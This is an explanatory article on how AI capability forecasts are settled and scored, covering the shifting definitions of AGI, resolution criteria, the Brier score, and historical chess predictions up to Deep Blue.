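# Judging AI milestones: the AGI label, declared achievements and the scoring of forecasts, as of late 2026

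## What a capability forecast is and what settles it

A capability forecast states in advance what AI systems will be able to do, and by what date. Some forecasts concern a narrow task, such as beating the world chess champion. Others concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), the usual label for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, though people differ on exactly what it requires. Judging a forecast requires knowing what the systems can do and having a rule for what counts as fulfilling it. People who agree on what the systems can do may still disagree on the rule.

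Suppose that in 2018 a forecaster predicted AGI by the end of 2023, and two of her colleagues later try to decide whether she was right. Both have used the best model of 2023. They agree that it writes working code and answers examination questions in law and medicine, but cannot learn a new job over several months. One thinks this breadth is what she predicted, while the other thinks a system that cannot learn a job is not general. Another week of testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already expect the same test results.

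In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in one of the most capable AI models of the time. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, interprets the dispute that followed as one in which people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

### Four dates

The date of a milestone can mean when the capability first exists, when someone declares it, when someone checks it, or when the relevant judges accept it. Suppose that in March a laboratory's unreleased model becomes able to do a tax accountant's work, and the company says so in June. In October an outside group confirms the claim by testing the model on files the company has never seen, and the accountants' professional body accepts it the following February. The gap between declaration and acceptance, here eight months, is the acceptance lag.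 A forecast of "by the end of the year" is right about existence, declaration and checking, but wrong about acceptance.

The order can vary, and acceptance may never come. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model before its developer announces anything. If a company declares a capability that does not exist, the declaration date is the only date.

The date of existence is usually the one people care about and the hardest to observe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, place it at the first moment a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. They doubt that controlled evaluation can always establish this date, because benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can demonstrate narrow performance, but the broad, real-world abilities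 of greatest concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. People often have to infer the date afterwards.

A forecast can be about any of the four, and a small change of wording can change which one. "AI will be able to do an accountant's work by 2027" is about existence. "A leading company will announce that its AI can do so" is about declaration. "A model will pass an independently run accountancy test" is about checking, and "most accountants will agree that AI can do their work" is about acceptance. Acceptance depends largely on the accountants, so someone can consistently expect the capability in 2027 and the agreement in 2035 or not at all.

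A forecast can also target a capability's deployment in widely used products, or the onset of measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. Sarma and colleagues separate both from the existence of the capability. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the initial adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for software, which can spread through the cloud almost at once.

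### Resolution criteria

Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules that set what counts as the event having happened and who decides. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities for future events, compares these criteria to a legal contract because forecasters agree to be scored under them. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The pooled forecast also becomes less informative because it averages answers to two different questions.

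Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define every term, think through the cases that would only just count, and say what happens if the named source stops publishing. They also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, the political scientist known for his forecasting tournaments. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event took place. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because a clairvoyant could see everything the machine does and still not know how to tell a goal its creators supplied from one they didn't. The guidelines suggest replacing such a question with several narrower ones that a clairvoyant could answer.

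"AGI" has the same defect, and *Best practices*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, uses it as an example of an ambiguous term. A platform that asks about AGI therefore has to narrow it to something people can verify. Sarma and colleagues point out that narrower targets are easier to reach, so platform forecasts probably give earlier dates for "AGI" than surveys that use a broader definition.

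### Ways to settle a question

The most mechanical way to settle a forecast is a fixed test. For example, a forecast that an AI system will score above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, can be settled by reading the score. But the test is a proxy for a quality nobody can measure directly, and the score can rise without the quality improving. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57 percent of the time, which raised the suspicion that the questions were in the model's training data. They also note that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, that differed substantially from the version it released. A careful question would specify which version of a model counts and under what conditions.

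An official body can also settle a question, and it matters whether the body's statement is the event itself or only evidence of it. Metaculus once asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency. The answer was July 23, 2022, the day it declared one, regardless of the state of the disease in the weeks before. With a question about American COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", forecasters want the true number and accept the agency's count as an approximation. Metaculus concedes that it is often unclear which of these two kinds a question is.

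A question can resolve as No even though the event happened, if the source named in its rules does not confirm it. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had been launched and had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile before the deadline, but the department declined to comment on the specifics, calling them a matter of national intelligence, and the exchange resolved the contract as No. Gil calls such a question misaligned, meaning that its wording is clear but does not match its intent. An ambiguous question, by contrast, is one whose wording allows more than one reading.

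A company's announcement is easy to observe and hard to dispute, but it settles only that the company made it. The company usually gains from a favourable verdict. Aguilera Briones compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but is still suspect. Sarma and colleagues report research finding that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own. "Will this company announce AGI by 2027?" is a good question about the company, but the answer does not measure the model's capability.

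Finally, judges can rule on cases that no author foresaw. Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide, for questions it thinks might be among the most important one percent on its platform. Forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen. Gil describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "restaurant" and "sell" covered; one candidate was a test kitchen that initially gave its cultured meat away. An arbiter ruled but was not certain the ruling was correct. Questions about general intelligence will leave even more room for interpretation.

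*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes front-loading the work, where question writers set out the details in advance, from back-loading it, where they state principles and leave the details to a later procedure. A fixed test is an extreme case of front-loading, and a panel is near the other end. Neither approach is always better. Gil notes that tight wording protects forecasters from an arbitrary judge but also stops a sensible judge from correcting for wording that doesn't match the question's intent.

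When no method can settle a question, Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question is not. It scores neither. The dispute over the 2018 forecast would belong under Annulled, because the facts were agreed and the wording was at fault. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8 percent for questions that moderators had reviewed. An expert checked 100 of the study's own AI-written questions by hand and annulled three because their data sources were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. The study's questions covered only the following three months, and Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write about more distant events.

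For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive only later. It could therefore rule in 2028 that a milestone was reached in 2026.

### The Brier score

Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

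Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A completely confident forecast scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores for each question.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A rule with this property is called proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule that lacks it, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Suppose you believe an event is 80 percent likely and you state a probability *p*. Under the simpler rule, your expected score is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is largest at *p* = 1, so the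 rule rewards you for claiming a certainty you do not have. Under the Brier score, your expected penalty is 0.8(1 − *p*)² + 0.2*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Bosse and colleagues observe that each question yields only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70 percent from a poor one of 60 percent. If events really happen 70 percent of the time, the better forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and the worse one's is 0.22. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected difference of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts from which to judge anyone's calibration, meaning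 whether events given a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

The score also assumes that the outcome is settled. Judges can agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it met the milestone. A forecast of 0.8 would then score 0.04 if the milestone is ruled met and 0.64 if it is not.

### Different definitions and drifting definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from forecasters using the same word for different targets. Their best numerical example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions of very advanced AI.

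HLMI is an example, because accounts of the same survey define it differently. As Aguilera Briones reports it, the survey's definition requires unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in their summary as outperforming humans at every task, but elsewhere they attach the same survey's results to a weaker definition, under which machines need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. This slip does not undermine the argument and, if anything, illustrates it. Language models wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked, and it does not claim to be a systematic review.

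The review doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement would vanish if everyone used one definition, but it says that substantial disagreement would remain, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a 2025 survey it cites, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. The experts differed this much even though the question leaves far less room for people to mean different things.

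Definitional drift is a change over time in what people take a term to require. Two forecasters who define a term differently in 2026 can discover this by asking each other, but drift can mislead a single careful reader who judges a 2010 forecast by what the term means today. A forecast that was right by its author's definition can look wrong if the requirements have since grown, and a wrong one can look right if they have shrunk.

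Written criteria offer some protection because they stay fixed when people start using a term differently. But they may then no longer match what people want to know, and the organisations they rely on can also change. Gil raises the case of one whose methods, leadership or focus shift until its reports no longer address the original question.

To establish drift, one needs to compare what the same community required of the word at two dates. Finding many definitions in use today is not enough. Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current systems are AGI against several families of definition, and finds that it holds only under the family based on task performance. This is one author's scoring, with sources from 2024 and 2025, so it is evidence of rival definitions within a short period. Aguilera Briones also asserts that the term spread as a marketing and fundraising label before it had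 testable content, and that interested parties supplied the content afterwards. That would be drift, or something close to it, but showing it requires older documents.

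## How the meaning of AGI has changed since 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that AGI and molecular manufacturing had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future wars. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Showing that a system met this definition would require comparing it with the brain and demonstrating that it could do the thinking in factories and armies.

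Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, reports that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007 and described AGI in it as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

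That wording doesn't compare the machine with a person. A chess program wouldn't qualify, because it solves only one kind of problem, but a system that solved many kinds moderately well and kept learning new ones could qualify even if it did worse than most adults at all of them. This looseness did little harm at the time. As the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in a 2026 essay, "general" distinguished the idea from narrow systems that each did one thing, such as recognising zip codes or filtering spam. Every existing system was so far from general that nobody needed an exact boundary.

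### A measure without a threshold

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make the underlying idea exact. They started from some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π is:

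Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

An environment here is anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a game, provided that a computer could in principle simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. In a toy example, an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Earning half the available reward in the simpler environment adds about 0.06 to an agent's score, while earning all of it in the more complex one adds less than 0.001.

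This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue performs poorly in the others.

The formula can't be used to settle a forecast about AGI, because K is not computable and can only be approximated, and no point on the scale marks where AGI begins. Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence, but later writing, such as Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, presents their sentence as a definition of AGI. Legg and Hutter also chose not to measure machines against people, as an IQ test measures one person against others, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread would keep changing as technology advanced. Most later definitions of AGI do compare machines with people.

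### The companies' definitions

OpenAI gave the term an economic meaning in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing a system against this definition would require a list of such work and a rule for deciding when the system covers most of it. A system that outperformed people only in well-paid office jobs, for example, might cover most work measured by wages but not by hours. One would also have to decide whether physical work counts, because if it does, AGI requires capable robots.

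*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that OpenAI probably did not mean its Charter's definition of AGI to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The paper approves of the definition's focus on what a system can do, but points out that a system produces economic value only once people use it. An AI doctor that the law keeps out of hospitals produces no value there, however good it is. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether a system only has to be capable of the work or also has to be deployed.

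Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A system's level depends on how well it performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging AGI" is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who already have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English.

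"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals, as they stood in September 2023, at the Emerging level, and said that the Competent level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. But it did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, and it left the benchmark for others to build. It is therefore easier to show that a system has not reached a level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, than to show that it has.

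Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and propose reporting where a system falls in the human distribution for each. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so the standard on each task is probably lower than in 2023. But a weakness in a single faculty is now visible, whereas previously a system could reach a level by passing most tasks. The researchers published no scores for real systems, and they consider existing tests inadequate for several of the faculties.

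### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores AI systems in ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. The paper's 33 authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

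Each domain is worth 10 points. The team divided these among narrower abilities, judged how far each model had mastered them, and added up the points, so that 100 percent means AGI. GPT-5, for example, scored 7 points in on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2 points), theory of mind (2) and planning (1), half marks for induction (2 of 4), and nothing for adaptation (0 of 1), the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

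| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points between the models, 10 come from seeing and hearing, neither of which GPT-4 could do in the team's assessment. Another 13 come from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, where a typical task is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier the same day.

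The total depends heavily on the decision to add the domain scores together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this comparison would favour scoring a model by its weakest domain, but then both models would get zero and the progress from 27 to 57 percent would disappear. They acknowledge that a total can also mislead, since a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also say that other weightings would be reasonable. These would change GPT-5's percentage, but it would still fall short of 100 percent under any scheme that gives some weight to memory storage.

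The human standard is less clear than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably score lower. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Scoring also depends partly on judgement, because people grade the framework's tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals.

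They assessed only these two models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model. Early that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in a good harness (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions). He doubted it would reach 100 percent in every domain. Researchers disagree about how much the harness should count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard external search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a lack of memory. A model that looked up yesterday's conversation in a file might therefore pass a memory test under Burnell's approach but fail one under Hendrycks's.

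Hendrycks and colleagues also said in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. That forecast is probably correct, but someone would have to grade the newest models to settle it.

### One model, several verdicts

Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that the leading language models of that year were already AGI. GPT-5 also qualifies by their standard, since it did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains above, but it doesn't meet the ten-domain definition because it scored 57 percent.

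GPT-5 is at least Emerging AGI on the DeepMind ladder. Whether it is Competent depends on which tasks are included and how many of them count as "most", and no list of tasks exists. Todd cites a 2025 update of the paper as saying that AI has not yet reached the Competent level, but the update still describes the models of September 2023 as current, so it is poor evidence about GPT-5.

Aguilera Briones thinks no one can decide whether current systems meet the Charter's economic definition of AGI without evidence of how much labour they can replace. Todd thinks they clearly don't meet it, because meeting it would mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. "Almost any job" is stricter than the Charter's "most economically valuable work", but he is probably right about GPT-5, since most jobs require people to retain what they learn from week to week.

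### Whether AGI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are already AGI because they are general. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, these models can discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Others have since reached the same conclusion, including a group from the University of California San Diego writing in *Nature* in February 2026.

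In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus objects to the 2023 essay's claim that the models are competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", so long as the task can be put in words and its results measured. His counterexamples are writing a biography without inventing facts and playing chess at grandmaster level without making illegal moves. Morris and colleagues object on similar grounds. They agree that generality is essential, but argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

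Grandmaster level is too high a standard in the chess example, because hardly any human reaches it. The illegal moves are better evidence, since a person who knows the rules well enough to play strongly rarely makes them. But Morris and colleagues concede that individual humans are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly across tasks, so a few failures alone cannot disqualify a machine.

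People disagree about how much a model's worst gaps should count. Those who look at the breadth of what it can do are inclined to call it AGI, while those who look for things that nearly every adult can do and the model cannot will say it isn't. Todd, who takes the second approach, judged in early 2026 that nearly everyone was still better than AI at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at running a vending machine while someone tries to scam the operator. Such examples can become outdated quickly, and he wrote months before the argument resumed over GPT-6 Astra in September.

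Some people reply that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd doubts this because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in basic skill. He adds that even if it were true, building that software is a large part of the problem, and AGI does not exist until someone has built it. He also worries that if people declare AGI too early, when life has barely changed, the public may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for systems that can do nearly everything a person can.

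### Three explanations of the drift

One explanation is that people raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" but give no dated examples. Legg and Hutter gave an older example about intelligence in general. People once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, but stopped once these tasks became trivial for machines. This pattern is called the AI effect, and its best-known cases are chess and Go.

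Written definitions of AGI do not seem to have become more demanding in the same way. Morris and colleagues assign several definitions to levels on their ladder. They place the most demanding, OpenAI's Charter, at Exceptional, and it dates from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The least demanding is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, from 2023, at Emerging. Definitions from 2008, 2015 and 2023 are in between, at Competent. This is only a rough check, because the sample is small and the placements are one team's judgement.

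Goertzel and Pennachin already required AGI to keep learning after its creation, so critics did not invent this requirement, which is the one GPT-5 fails most badly. Informal standards may still have risen. Many people who would have called GPT-5 an AGI if they had seen it in 2010 might refuse to now, and published definitions would not show this change.

Toner argues instead that the meaning was always vague, and that this began to matter only when systems came close. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From far away, the cloud looks like a point that people can usefully gesture at. Today's systems are inside it, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others'. She adds that AI capabilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. If AI had advanced evenly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions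 at about the same time. Because progress is jagged, it may meet them years apart.

The documents fit Toner's account well. Gubrud's definition required a system to rival the brain, Goertzel and Pennachin's required self-control and learning, and OpenAI's required it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, all before any system came close to qualifying. If Toner is right, much of what looks like a change in meaning is an old disagreement that people have only recently had reason to notice. But her account does not explain why a single organisation would change its wording. In February 2023 OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, and it has reportedly also discussed with Microsoft a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

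Companies may also have shaped the definition to suit their own interests, as Aguilera Briones argues. The most obvious examples are the economic definitions, which Marcus regards as a retreat from the original cognitive idea. He argues that separate narrow systems could, in principle, take over every job one at a time without any of them being general. That is a good objection to the Charter as a definition of general intelligence. However, he lists the Charter among the redefinitions that came after OpenAI's phrase of February 2023, when it is in fact five years older. Gubrud's 1997 definition also included replacing human intelligence in industry, long before there was an AGI company to profit from it.

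Motives are hard to test because a company could lower the bar to claim a success or keep it high to go on raising money for a goal it has not reached. Morris and colleagues put Google's own chatbot on the same low level as ChatGPT, which does not seem intended to flatter the company's product. The profit threshold is the best candidate for a commercially motivated definition, since profit is a poor measure of intelligence and, as Marcus observes, the iPhone would have met the threshold long ago.

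### How stable the meaning has been

Marcus also denies that the term was ever very unclear. In May 2023 he described AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, who probably also coined the term independently, all approved the wording. Marcus says that others have changed their criteria for AGI while he has kept his.

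The approval of the people who coined the term carries some weight, but it shows what they accepted in 2023. Goertzel's 2007 book does not require human-level reliability. Legg's definitions are a better test because he put his name to several over almost twenty years. All involve doing a wide range of things, and those since 2023 explicitly include learning new ones. The comparison group has changed, from none in 2007 to people in general in 2008, skilled adults in 2023 and adults with a secondary education in 2026. A system that did accounts better than most adults but worse than most accountants would meet one of these standards and fail another.

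Marcus's own position has also shifted slightly. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had proposed concrete tests of AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He later co-wrote the ten-domain definition, which leaves out physical abilities. The core idea of AGI has stayed fairly stable, but the details that decide whether a particular system qualifies have changed.

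Aguilera Briones proposes to settle those details before anyone judges a claim. His procedure rates each candidate definition's fitness for public use on five criteria. It also records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies and checks the result, and who may revise it. He expects people to keep disagreeing however much evidence about capabilities they have, because calling something intelligent is partly a value judgement. This is sensible advice for new forecasts and contracts, and close to what forecasting platforms already do, but it cannot settle how to judge a forecast from 2010 whose author never defined her terms.

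Others would rather drop the term. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that AGI has no clear finish line and is not a very useful term, though seven months later Hendrycks and Schmidt helped write a definition with a finish line at 100 percent. Their 2025 paper with Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommended watching specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Toner and Todd also favour specific milestones, and both include the full automation of AI research. For AI far beyond today's, Toner accepts "superintelligence", which she considers just as fuzzy as AGI but still too far away for the fuzziness to matter.

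## Chess and Go: milestones reached and then discounted

Forecasts about chess and Go avoid the main difficulty with forecasts of AGI, because the rules of the game decide who won. Hardly anyone disputed the results when computers beat leading human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. People disagreed about what the results meant, and some who had said in advance what a win would show changed their minds afterward.

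### The four predictions of 1957

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and it appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition.
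2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or descriptions in words of what such programs are like.

The chess prediction is the easiest to score, and it was wrong. No computer was near championship strength in 1967, so the exception about the rules makes no difference. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty-nine and a half years after the speech. Even then it did not become champion, because Kasparov had not put his title at stake, as Chabris explains in *Brave New Chess World*.

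The theorem prediction is less precise, since someone has to judge what is "important". The closest match Sullivan (1997) could think of, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory, which solved an algebra problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The software proved the theorem, but a person had proposed it, so the proof meets only half of "discover and prove". The prediction was wrong on any reading unless someone can produce a candidate from before the end of 1967.

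Nobody can score the music prediction because Simon didn't specify which critics had to accept the music, or how many. In the same speech, he said that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. The prediction had almost come true before he made it if one such judge is enough, but it almost certainly failed if most critics have to agree.

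Simon and Newell's prediction about psychology could be scored by counting the theories in the journals of 1967, though the counter would have to decide how loosely a theory could describe a program and still count. The count would probably show that they were wrong. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect early enthusiasm because its co-founder favoured the new approach. In 1965–1966 its staff spent 56 of the computer's 83 hours of weekly use on debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thinking. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

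Three of the four predictions therefore failed, and the fourth cannot be scored. Simon nevertheless called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in *Citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that the direction was right. Conversable Economist's *1957: When machines that think, learn and create arrived* (2020) similarly argues that the predictions were not necessarily incorrect, but that the problems were harder than Simon and Newell had thought. That is too generous, because every prediction included the deadline "within ten years".

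Simon also made a much larger claim in the speech, without giving a date. He said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people use them about humans. Their reply gave Bellman no test to apply, and the claim is as hard to score as most forecasts of AGI.

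### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. As Levy tells it in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat him within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. The £500 was more than half a year's salary for Levy. He bet that he would not lose a chess match against a computer within ten years, according to his account in HuffPost UK, *The Games Computers Play*.

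These terms name a player, a deadline and an event that chess players already know how to judge. In August 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, in Toronto and won 3.5–1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. He lost one game, so McCarthy's original remark that a program would be able to beat Levy had arguably come true. The bet avoided this argument because it was about a match rather than a single game.

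Levy won his bet but was not a reliable forecaster of computer chess. In 1973, in a passage that appears on PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. He did win a second bet covering the next five years, but he was wrong about the champion. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player. By his own account, Levy later published an article predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning champion in 1997.

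### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2, as Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records. An improved version won a rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Deep Blue relied mainly on brute force. It searched about 200 million sequences of moves per second, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move with the best prospects.

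Some chess players doubted that the better player had won. A grandmaster whose recollections appear on Chess Tigers is convinced that Kasparov was still much stronger than the computer and lost because his nerves failed. He could be right, because a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of which player is stronger. If he is, a forecast that computers would be better than people at chess had not yet come true, though a forecast that a computer would beat the champion in a match had.

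The larger argument was over whether Deep Blue was intelligent, and it began before Deep Blue had won a match. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report of February 1996 in The Spokesman-Review, Simon said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. He admitted that his chess prediction had been wrong. He had expected computers to reach the level of people through selectivity, the ability to know where to look, but they had done it through brute force. Deep Blue also discarded useless lines of play, though, so he thought that it and human players combined brute force and selectivity in different proportions. The philosopher John Searle replied that a machine that beats people at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that beats them at arithmetic, because he believed human intelligence requires consciousness.

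After the first match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to win. A few days after the second, he wrote about his mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue* (McDermott, 1997). He agrees that Deep Blue is not really intelligent, because it can do only one thing. It cannot pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it has just won. But he rejects the common argument that it has no intelligence because it searches "blindly". He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron understands nothing about chess either, so if blind steps ruled out intelligence, they would also rule it out in people. He calls Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

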